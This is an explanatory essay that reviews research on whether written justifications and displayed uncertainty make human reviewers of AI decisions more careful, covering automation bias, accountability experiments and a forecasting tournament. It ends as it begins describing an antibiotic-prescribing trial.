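# Written justification and displayed uncertainty as ways to make human review of AI decisions effective

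## What does an overseer of AI decisions do, and why does review so often turn into approval?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight of AI broadly, as supervision by at least one natural person who typically has authority to influence the system's operation or effects. Banks rely on it when a model scores loan applications, hospitals when software reads scans, and courts when a risk tool rates defendants. The definition includes engineers who adjust or shut down a whole system, but much of the research concerns overseers who review outputs one at a time and accept, change or reject each of them.

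Many laws and organisations depend on people to oversee AI decisions, but these overseers often approve almost everything. Two remedies come up repeatedly. A justification requirement makes the overseer record a reason for a decision. Displayed uncertainty gives the overseer some indication of how sure the system is, such as a range or a probability, instead of only a single answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists both among the known ways to prevent rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review. Whether either can work depends on what goes wrong when people review AI decisions.

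When a customer applies for a loan, a bank's model might process her income, debts and payment history and return "decline". The loan officer who reviews this output has the same file, and perhaps a letter from her employer that the model was not given. To review the output properly, he has to form his own view of the case, compare it with the output, work out why they differ if they do, and judge which to believe. If his final decision differs from the output, it is called an override. A proper review may take twenty minutes, while confirming the output takes one click, and someone who later sees only the word "confirmed" cannot tell whether he reviewed the case or just clicked.

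The officer can err by accepting a wrong output, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting a right one, which is called under-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is conduct, from trust, which is a state of mind, noting that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer who distrusts the model but confirms its outputs because forty more files are waiting is still relying on it.

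Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it missed, without adequate checking. It produces two kinds of error. The officer makes an error of commission if he follows the model's advice to decline a sound applicant although the payslips in the file contradict it. He makes an error of omission if the bank's software fails to flag a forged payslip and he does not check it because he saw no flag. Researchers first documented both in settings such as aviation, with older automation, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds similar patterns in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The difference matters for the remedies because a form that requires the officer to explain why he accepts a recommendation at least directs him to something on the screen, but he has nothing to explain when an alert never appeared.

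### Why the checking stops

Review often turns into approval partly because the system is usually right. The better the model, the fewer errors the overseer finds, so each check seems less worth the effort. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable, high-performing system, because people then have a rational reason to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad follows for a while, they may slip into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

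Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that it is a mistake to assume operators with the formal authority to override a system will feel free to use it. Some hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, and others feel unqualified to challenge it. Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists'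 accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

The layout of the task can also encourage approval. RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend, gives its assessment first and then offers staff two buttons, one to validate it and one to modify it. Staff never have to state a judgement of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites an agreement rate of 96.8%, although only 18% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value).

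Review can also fail when the overseer is making an effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) while the agents wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Making such people work harder would not obviously help, since they already believed they had checked.

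### What an agreement rate hides

The RisCanvi figure may be as damning as it looks, but an agreement rate alone cannot show whether a review is any good. For example, suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000 cases, and each overrides 50 outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 | 45 |
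| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 55 | 95 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 60 | 140 |

If every case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always introduces an error. So if the system makes E errors and the reviewer overrides w wrong outputs and r right ones, the final number of errors is E − w + r. That gives 100 − 45 + 5 = 60 for reviewer A and 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 for reviewer B. Review reduces errors only when w is greater than r, but the agreement rate depends only on their sum, which is 50 for both reviewers. With an agreement rate of 95%, the final number of errors can therefore be anywhere from 50 to 150.

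Reviewer B does worse than no reviewer, since the system alone would have left 100 errors. He also does no better than chance. One output in ten is wrong, so a person who reversed 50 files at random would, on average, reverse 5 wrong outputs and 45 right ones.

The same arithmetic separates three outcomes that people often confuse: whether overseers agree with the AI less, whether they catch more of its errors, and whether the final decisions improve. Suppose a reviewer confirms every AI decision, leaving all 100 errors in place. His manager demands more critical engagement, and he starts to review like reviewer B. He now agrees less often and catches 5 errors instead of none, but the final decisions contain 140 errors instead of 100. A study that reported only the first outcome, or only the first two, would have made the demand look like a success.

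The count gives every error equal weight, although a bad loan may cost a bank far more than turning away a good customer. It also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in most offices nobody does, at least not at the time. Agreement rates are presumably so popular because an organisation can compute them from its own logs without that knowledge.

### An assumption in forty-one policies

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that a reviewer will resemble A. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 documents that prescribe or guide human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of US risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare.

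Green found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the outcome. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output.

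Green argues that all three approaches rest on an assumption that policymakers rarely tested, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can easily satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign everything. People who have real discretion mostly use it badly, on his reading of the research. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, regularly override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that if review does not work, requiring it gives agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and shifts the blame for harm to the low-level staff who operate them.

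The evidence is not uniform. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes. Some of the judges' overrides may not have been errors, because a judge who detains a defendant against the tool's advice may put more weight on public safety than its designers did. That would not explain harsher treatment at the same score, however. Still, Green's central claim is that human oversight does not work reliably, and occasional successes do not refute that. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting the algorithm.

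### Two tests of the assumption

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the larger tests with working professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human review stops a discriminatory system from producing discriminatory results. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the most compact description of the design.

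The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each did sums for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and played a trust game, which stood in for repaying a loan. In the game, the player received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back. The team then trained two kinds of model on these data. The "generic" one used gender and nationality among its inputs and came to favour men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" one left out both inputs.

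Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see grades from the fair AI and 477 to see grades from the generic AI. They told the participants who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

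The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, but neither very much. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher than for the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. The advice still changed outcomes. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly with an AI as without one.

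Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The study therefore fits poorly with the usual account, in which overseers approve whatever the AI recommends. These overseers often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreement did not filter out the discrimination. Participants had only a few euros at stake and got no feedback on whether they had chosen well, so the 55% figure is probably a poor guide to compliance in a real bank. Their failure to distinguish the two systems is harder to dismiss, because the researchers had told them how the systems differed.

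The second experiment isolates accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national mathematics test. For each of 20 student profiles, participants received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose estimates that were practically identical across the two sources, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The estimate automatically became the answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

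The estimates missed the truth by 18.0 percentiles on average when people could adjust them and by 17.4 when they could not, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the estimates they could adjust, so passivity does not explain the loss of accuracy, but they did not focus on the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better estimates, and moved them less when they did, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. They still reported more confidence in their answers than the people who could not change the estimates.

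A single guessing task is limited evidence. The participants were not experts and had exactly the same information as the model, so a profile that misled the model could easily mislead them too. An overseer with information the system lacks, like the loan officer with the employer's letter, starts from a better position. This weakness is common in the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

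### What an overseer needs

The people in these two experiments failed for different reasons, and a framework from Sterz and colleagues helps identify those reasons. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer whose overrides the bank reverses by default does not have it.
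- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it. This does not require perfect knowledge.
- Self-control, or agency: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job the role calls for. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

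On the account Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any estimate and had money at stake, but they lacked epistemic access because they had no way to tell a good estimate from a bad one. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also had power over the decisions and knew which system they were dealing with, but their intentions were more doubtful. In follow-up interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and the experiment paid them for picking high performers. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, in which the same person has to get the best result for the employer and guard against unfairness.

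Displayed uncertainty addresses epistemic access. If the officer's screen showed that the model was barely more confident in "decline" than in "approve", he would know to spend his twenty minutes on this file and perhaps not on the next. The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which give a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, for roughly this reason. The scores help only if they are informative. If a system gave high scores to its wrong answers, the officer would be led to skip the files he ought to open.

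Requiring written reasons is meant to create accountability, the expectation of having to explain one's decision to someone else. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that an overseer who feels accountable will try harder to understand the case, stay more attentive, and keep intentions that fit the role, though they add that accountability may also cause stress. A justification requirement is therefore meant mainly to support self-control and fitting intentions. It adds no new information, so it can improve epistemic access only indirectly, by prompting the overseer to read what is already in the file.

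Neither remedy gives an overseer causal power. In an experiment on the oversight of drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who did. If someone in that position writes a reason, it documents a decision they did not really make. Lack of time can also limit causal power, because an overseer with seconds per case may be unable to act on a doubt raised by the displayed uncertainty, and writing a justification takes up some of those seconds.

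A justification requirement can also damage the overseer's intentions, which it is supposed to improve. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who must file a report after every override but not after an acceptance. If he suspects that an output is wrong but doubts he could explain why to his superiors, he may let it stand.

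## Does having to justify a decision make people check the machine more carefully?

A bank that wants its loan officers to stop confirming the AI's outputs with one click could make them type a reason for every decision. The bank hopes this will change how the officer reads the file, since the typing itself does nothing for the applicant. The requirement might change the officer's reading in several ways, which people often confuse.

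The officer may read differently because he expects to explain himself. If he thinks his manager will ask why he declined an applicant, he has a motive to look for anything the manager might bring up, including the payslips that contradict the model. This effect occurs before he decides, and expecting to explain himself in conversation would produce it just as well as expecting to do so in writing.

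Writing a justification may also help when nobody reads it. An officer with a vague sense that an applicant is risky has to put it into words, and may find that nothing in the file supports it. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) similarly expected that forecasters who must defend their thinking would try to make their tacit knowledge explicit. But they thought this would make the explanations more useful to other people, and suspected it might distract the forecasters from finding better ways to forecast.

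Finally, a written reason leaves a record. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) includes recorded decisions among the measures that researchers have suggested against biased judgement, because a track record may reveal a bias that a single decision cannot. An auditor who reads 200 of the officer's reasons and finds the same sentence in 190 of them has reason to question how carefully he reviews cases. But the record doesn't correct the current decision, and it improves later ones only if someone reads it and acts on it. The paper also warns that attempts to remove automation bias can go too far. If overseers come to distrust AI outputs systematically, the extra errors harm both the organisation and the people whose cases they decide.

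The effects of expecting to be questioned about a decision and of writing down the reasons for it can occur separately. A person can expect an interview and write nothing, or write a private note that no one will ask about. Much of the research on accountability consists of experiments on interviews, which cannot show whether a text box for written reasons helps.

### When accountability improves thinking

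Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always influences how people decide, "but it's not always good". He described it as who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. He and Jennifer Lerner had earlier reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), is still the usual starting point for claims that accountability will make overseers more careful.

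*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) recounts encouraging early experiments. Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to whatever information they had received first and were less likely to attribute someone's behaviour to character while ignoring the circumstances. A study he conducted with Jae Il Kim found that they processed information more thoroughly and self-critically. The result about first impressions looks especially relevant to an overseer who sees the model's "decline" before opening the file, although none of these experiments involved a machine.

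Lerner and Tetlock found, according to Wilkins, that having to justify a decision usually helped most when people learned of this requirement before deciding and did not know their audience's views. Other research, much of it reviewed by Tetlock and his colleagues, suggests that it also matters whether the audience judges the reasoning or only the result.

Telling people before they decide that they will have to justify the decision guards against reasons invented afterwards. If the officer learns this only after declining an applicant, the easiest way to defend his decision is to collect whatever supports it. A permanent rule that everyone at the bank knows about may not prevent this, because the text box on each file may still open only after he has clicked "decline". He knew in general that he would have to give a reason, but he may not have started to think of one until he had decided.

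People are less likely to conform when they must justify a decision to someone whose views they do not know. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a thesis on staff appraisals, summarises Tetlock's findings that people shift towards the view of the person they must answer to if they know it, and may also rationalise their earlier decisions more often. If they do not know it, they think in a more vigilant and complex way. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) explain in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who cannot tell what the audience wants look for the most broadly defensible position, which requires considering the case from several sides. When they can tell, they have the easier option of agreeing.

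People can still conform when having to justify their judgements in writing has made them more accurate. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, 247 students watched video scenes of four fictional subordinates at work and rated their performance. The researchers knew the correct ratings because they had chosen how many good and bad scenes to show of each subordinate. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately. The researchers also told some students that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Of the students told this, those who had to justify their ratings rated more favourably than those who did not.

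Professionals do something similar. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was socially acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

This result is awkward for AI oversight because overseers can often guess what their audience thinks. Wilkins doubts that the audience is unknown in many real settings, where people answer to managers or voters. Suppose a loan officer's manager bought the model, and he hears in meetings how much time it saves. He has good reason to think that agreeing with the model will please her, and if he has to explain his decisions to her, he may well agree more often. In a department whose head thinks the model is a mistake, the same requirement could make him agree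 less often. A change in his agreement rate would not show that he had checked more carefully in either department.

The wording of the request may matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or friendly curiosity into something closer to a prosecution. They say the effects of such signals have not yet been fully investigated. Still, a box labelled "Justify your decision" probably affects reviewers differently from one labelled "What did you see in this file?"

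### Judging the reasoning or the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A written reason suits process accountability because a manager can assess it on the day of the decision, before anyone knows whether the loan applicant would have repaid.

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured judging people on how they reach a decision rather than on its outcome. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which this made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, improved the calibration of their probability judgements, and led them to search for information more thoroughly. Psychologists have offered two main explanations. The first is that people who answer only for results may become too anxious to think flexibly, while those who answer for their method know they are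 safe if it is defensible. The second is that outcome accountability gives people no guidance on how to decide, which Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, who ran one of the experiments, compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

The findings are mixed. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern at once. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave participants an explicit rule for a task with uncertain answers. Those who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to use the rule and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues see this as evidence that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But an overseer who showed the same ingenuity by rejecting correct outputs from a model that usually outperforms him would be under-relying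 on it.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants who answered for their process did not know what the evaluator would count as a good one, and that uncertainty encourages even-handed thinking. Employees usually do know, because their organisation has guidelines and accepted practices, and they can satisfy an evaluator by following them whether or not the practices are good. Most participants under process accountability also expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while those under outcome accountability sometimes got only a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may have come from that difference in treatment.

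Chang and colleagues tested both forms over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, could add written explanations, and could update both until a question closed. All first took a 90-minute online forecasting course, which taught them, for instance, to look up how often similar events had happened.

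The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating often and linking to sources. For the other half, about eleven fellow forecasters rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training. The process group also received examples of well-written explanations. With trained readers and monthly feedback, this was a serious attempt to make a justification requirement work as intended.

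The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% on two-option questions scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts and how often reading an explanation led someone to change a forecast.

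| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The people whose explanations counted most wrote the most persuasive ones and made the least accurate forecasts. When readers changed a forecast, they moved it in the right direction 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the writer was in. But the effort of explaining did not make the writers themselves more accurate. In every group, people who reported using the methods from the course were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate.

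The difference is modest. On two-option questions, a person who always gave about 63% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.28, and one who always gave about 59% would score 0.33. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller than it was for group averages, and it disappeared on one of the two measures of accuracy. But the gap grew over the season, as Chang and colleagues had predicted. They thought people who answer for results would keep experimenting and learn from their mistakes, while people who answer for process would stay close to the guidelines.

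Chang and colleagues also report that a group with no accountability did much worse, with a score of 0.41. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the main experiment, but recruited its members separately through press coverage of earlier tournaments. The group also had no training, although training made no significant difference in a side comparison, and received no feedback on its forecasts. People who never learn how the questions turned out have less chance to improve, whether or not they have to answer to anyone.

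Outcome accountability is hard for a bank to use because feedback on loan decisions is slow or missing. The forecasters learned the answers about three times a month, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and never learns whether a declined applicant would have. A manager may then have little to judge except the written reasons, and the tournament suggests that officers would become good at writing them. Judging forecasters on both their reasons and their accuracy worked almost as well as judging accuracy alone, so an organisation that learns some outcomes could also judge both.

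### Experiments with automated aids

None of this involves a machine whose advice might be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Much of the experimental work behind that idea was done in flight simulators in the 1990s.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of task involved. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned, watched gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended actions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and other instruments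 were always accurate, so anyone who checked the instruments could catch every error.

Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and 23% followed it every time. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. No one in this experiment was held accountable for their decisions, so the results show how much room accountability would have to improve performance on this kind of task.

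The same researchers tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias in a simulated cockpit. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. The two papers overlap in authors, methods and samples, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

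In the experiment with pilots, the accountability demands that the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. A difference appeared only in a later analysis that compared pilots who reported feeling accountable with those who did not. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, whatever a researcher tells them beforehand. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable afterwards. Neither possibility gives an organisation much reason to expect that imposing accountability would make its less careful staff check more.

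A simpler explanation for the null result may be that commercial pilots are already accountable for their flying every working day, so one more demand from a researcher might not add much. If so, professional overseers in hospitals and courts could respond just as weakly, while students, who normally aren't accountable to anyone for a simulated flight, would respond more.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An overseer who has to write down his reasons could honestly make the same mistake. Because payslips usually support the model's recommendation, he might write that they did in this case without having opened them, and neither he nor the manager who reads his reasons would notice.

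Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a more favourable result in 2000. As Wilkins summarises it, participants whom the researchers held accountable followed wrong instructions less often and missed fewer events that the aid had not announced. Better checking was therefore associated with accountability imposed by the researchers, and not only with the participants' own sense of duty. A form attached to each recommendation would not obviously reduce missed events, but people who expect to answer for their overall performance have a reason to keep watching the gauges when the aid gives no alert.

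In a later experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

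Accountable people could have produced this result by checking the aid and catching its mistakes. They could also have produced it by paying less attention to the aid's advice, good or bad, since a person who ignores advice performs equally well whatever its quality. The difference matters when an aid is right 95% of the time, because people who ignore it are usually ignoring correct advice. The study also had only about 13 students in each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability.

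Accountability can change how people work with a machine without improving the joint result. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports an experiment that Wilkins ran for his thesis. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. Wilkins suspected that the presence of an authority figure had contributed to earlier results, so no researcher posed as one.

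The people who expected an interview shared more than the comparison group. Their own scores and their partners' scores also differed significantly between the groups, but the combined score did not. The groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which Wilkins used to measure whether participants felt accountable. He had told the comparison group that he was not collecting data, so the groups differed both in whether they expected to explain themselves and in whether they thought anyone was watching.

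### Responsibility, money and liability

Organisations often just tell overseers that they are responsible for the decision, which is easier than arranging interviews. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this on a task similar to those that concern regulators. Participants selected job applicants using an AI dashboard that analysed the applications and recommended candidates. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision.

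Kupfer and colleagues expected participants to check more when told about errors or about their own responsibility. The information about errors did increase checking, but participants who were told of their responsibility did not score higher on the measures of checking. Participants who checked more selected more suitable applicants.

This counts against relying on a line in a job description to prevent rubber-stamping, but less clearly against requiring people to justify their decisions. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain one's actions to someone. Kupfer and colleagues told participants about their obligation, and a person can fully accept an obligation without expecting to be asked about a particular applicant.

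Money can also make a decision matter to the person making it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. For each of 24 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half of the time. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and for another third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

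The researchers expected the threat of a loss to improve reliance, which they measured in two ways: how often people who started with a wrong answer took correct advice, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. The threat improved neither, and mostly seemed to make things worse. Under it, participants who saw no explanation of the AI's advice kept their right answers about 6% less often. Those who saw an explanation written by a chatbot kept theirs 8% less often and also took correct advice about 5% less often. These differences are tentative, because pressure was not a statistically significant predictor of either kind of reliance. The time limit had a larger effect and lowered accuracy.

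The penalty resembles outcome accountability, but without the feedback that seemed to help the forecasters. Participants received no feedback after two practice reviews, so they could not learn which advice to trust. They were also poor at telling fake reviews from real ones. A person in that position can care a great deal about being right and still have no basis for a better decision. This fits the account from Sterz and colleagues, in which good intentions cannot make up for a lack of epistemic access. Requiring a written justification would presumably have the same problem, because an overseer who cannot see that an output is wrong cannot explain why it is.

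Public officials would be better test subjects than paid volunteers. In a survey experiment with Dutch participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they propose to repeat the experiment and make some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. The experiment would test whether accountability changes which advice people accept, which is valuable because a reviewer who accepted less advice overall but kept the same stereotypes would not be a better safeguard.

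*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a trial registered in March 2026, should help to distinguish between things that are usually grouped together as "accountability". Participants forecast demand for products, most of them with an AI tool. In one experiment, some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors and others that a separate analytics team is. Another experiment separates liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the output). Dharanikota and Ilango plan to include about 400 people in each experiment, and the trial is due to run until December 2027.

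Their main measure is the weight that a person puts on the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

If someone first predicts sales of 100 units, the AI predicts 140, and the person settles on 130, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The weight measures how much the person relied on the AI, but not whether that reliance was justified. In this example, following the advice brings the forecast closer to actual sales if they are 135 but takes it further away if they are 90, so Dharanikota and Ilango will also compare the forecasts with actual demand.

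### What is missing from these experiments

All these studies of automated aids changed what people expected, what they were responsible for or what they stood to lose. León and colleagues led participants to expect an interview, Kupfer and colleagues used a statement of responsibility, and Haduong and Smith used a financial penalty. The flight and combat experiments varied accountability, but their published summaries do not describe participants writing a reason for accepting or rejecting each output. The design that Dharanikota and Ilango registered does not include this step either.

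Two of the experiments without AI involved writing. Students who had to justify their ratings of subordinates in writing were more accurate than people who did not have to justify anything. Forecasters in the process group, who earned part of their score from their written explanations, were less accurate than forecasters who were accountable for results. These findings are compatible with the view that writing reasons is better than no accountability and worse than accountability for results, but two such different tasks are weak evidence for it. The best-known field test of written reasons, a trial with doctors who prescribed antibiotics, did not involve AI advice either.

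A direct test would randomly assign some overseers to write a reason for each acceptance and rejection, include some AI outputs known to be wrong, and count the errors left in the final decisions. There appears to be no such experiment, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The claim that written justification makes people check AI more carefully is therefore an inference from studies in which people expected to be interviewed about their decisions, rather than having to type reasons into a text box.

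A text box could do less or more than the interview experiments suggest. If accountability works mainly because people picture a conversation with someone who may ask an unexpected question, a text box that feeds a database will do less than the interviews did. The effect may be weaker still when a reviewer types the same kind of reason for the fortieth time in a day. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments appear to be short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. But if putting a thought into words exposes its gaps, the text box might work better than the interview experiments suggest, because they leave out that benefit.

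## What happened when doctors had to write down their reasons?

The best evidence on written reasons comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing by American doctors. Viruses cause most colds, flu and acute bronchitis, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. A team led by Daniella Meeker tested three remedies, including a required written reason, with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and published the results in 2016. The trial measured what the clinicians prescribed in their daily work.

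*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's protocol, describes how the requirement worked. If a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an illness that does not need one, an alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline. To go ahead, the clinician had to tick a box and type a reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The alert stated that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. A clinician who typed nothing could still prescribe, but the record would then state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

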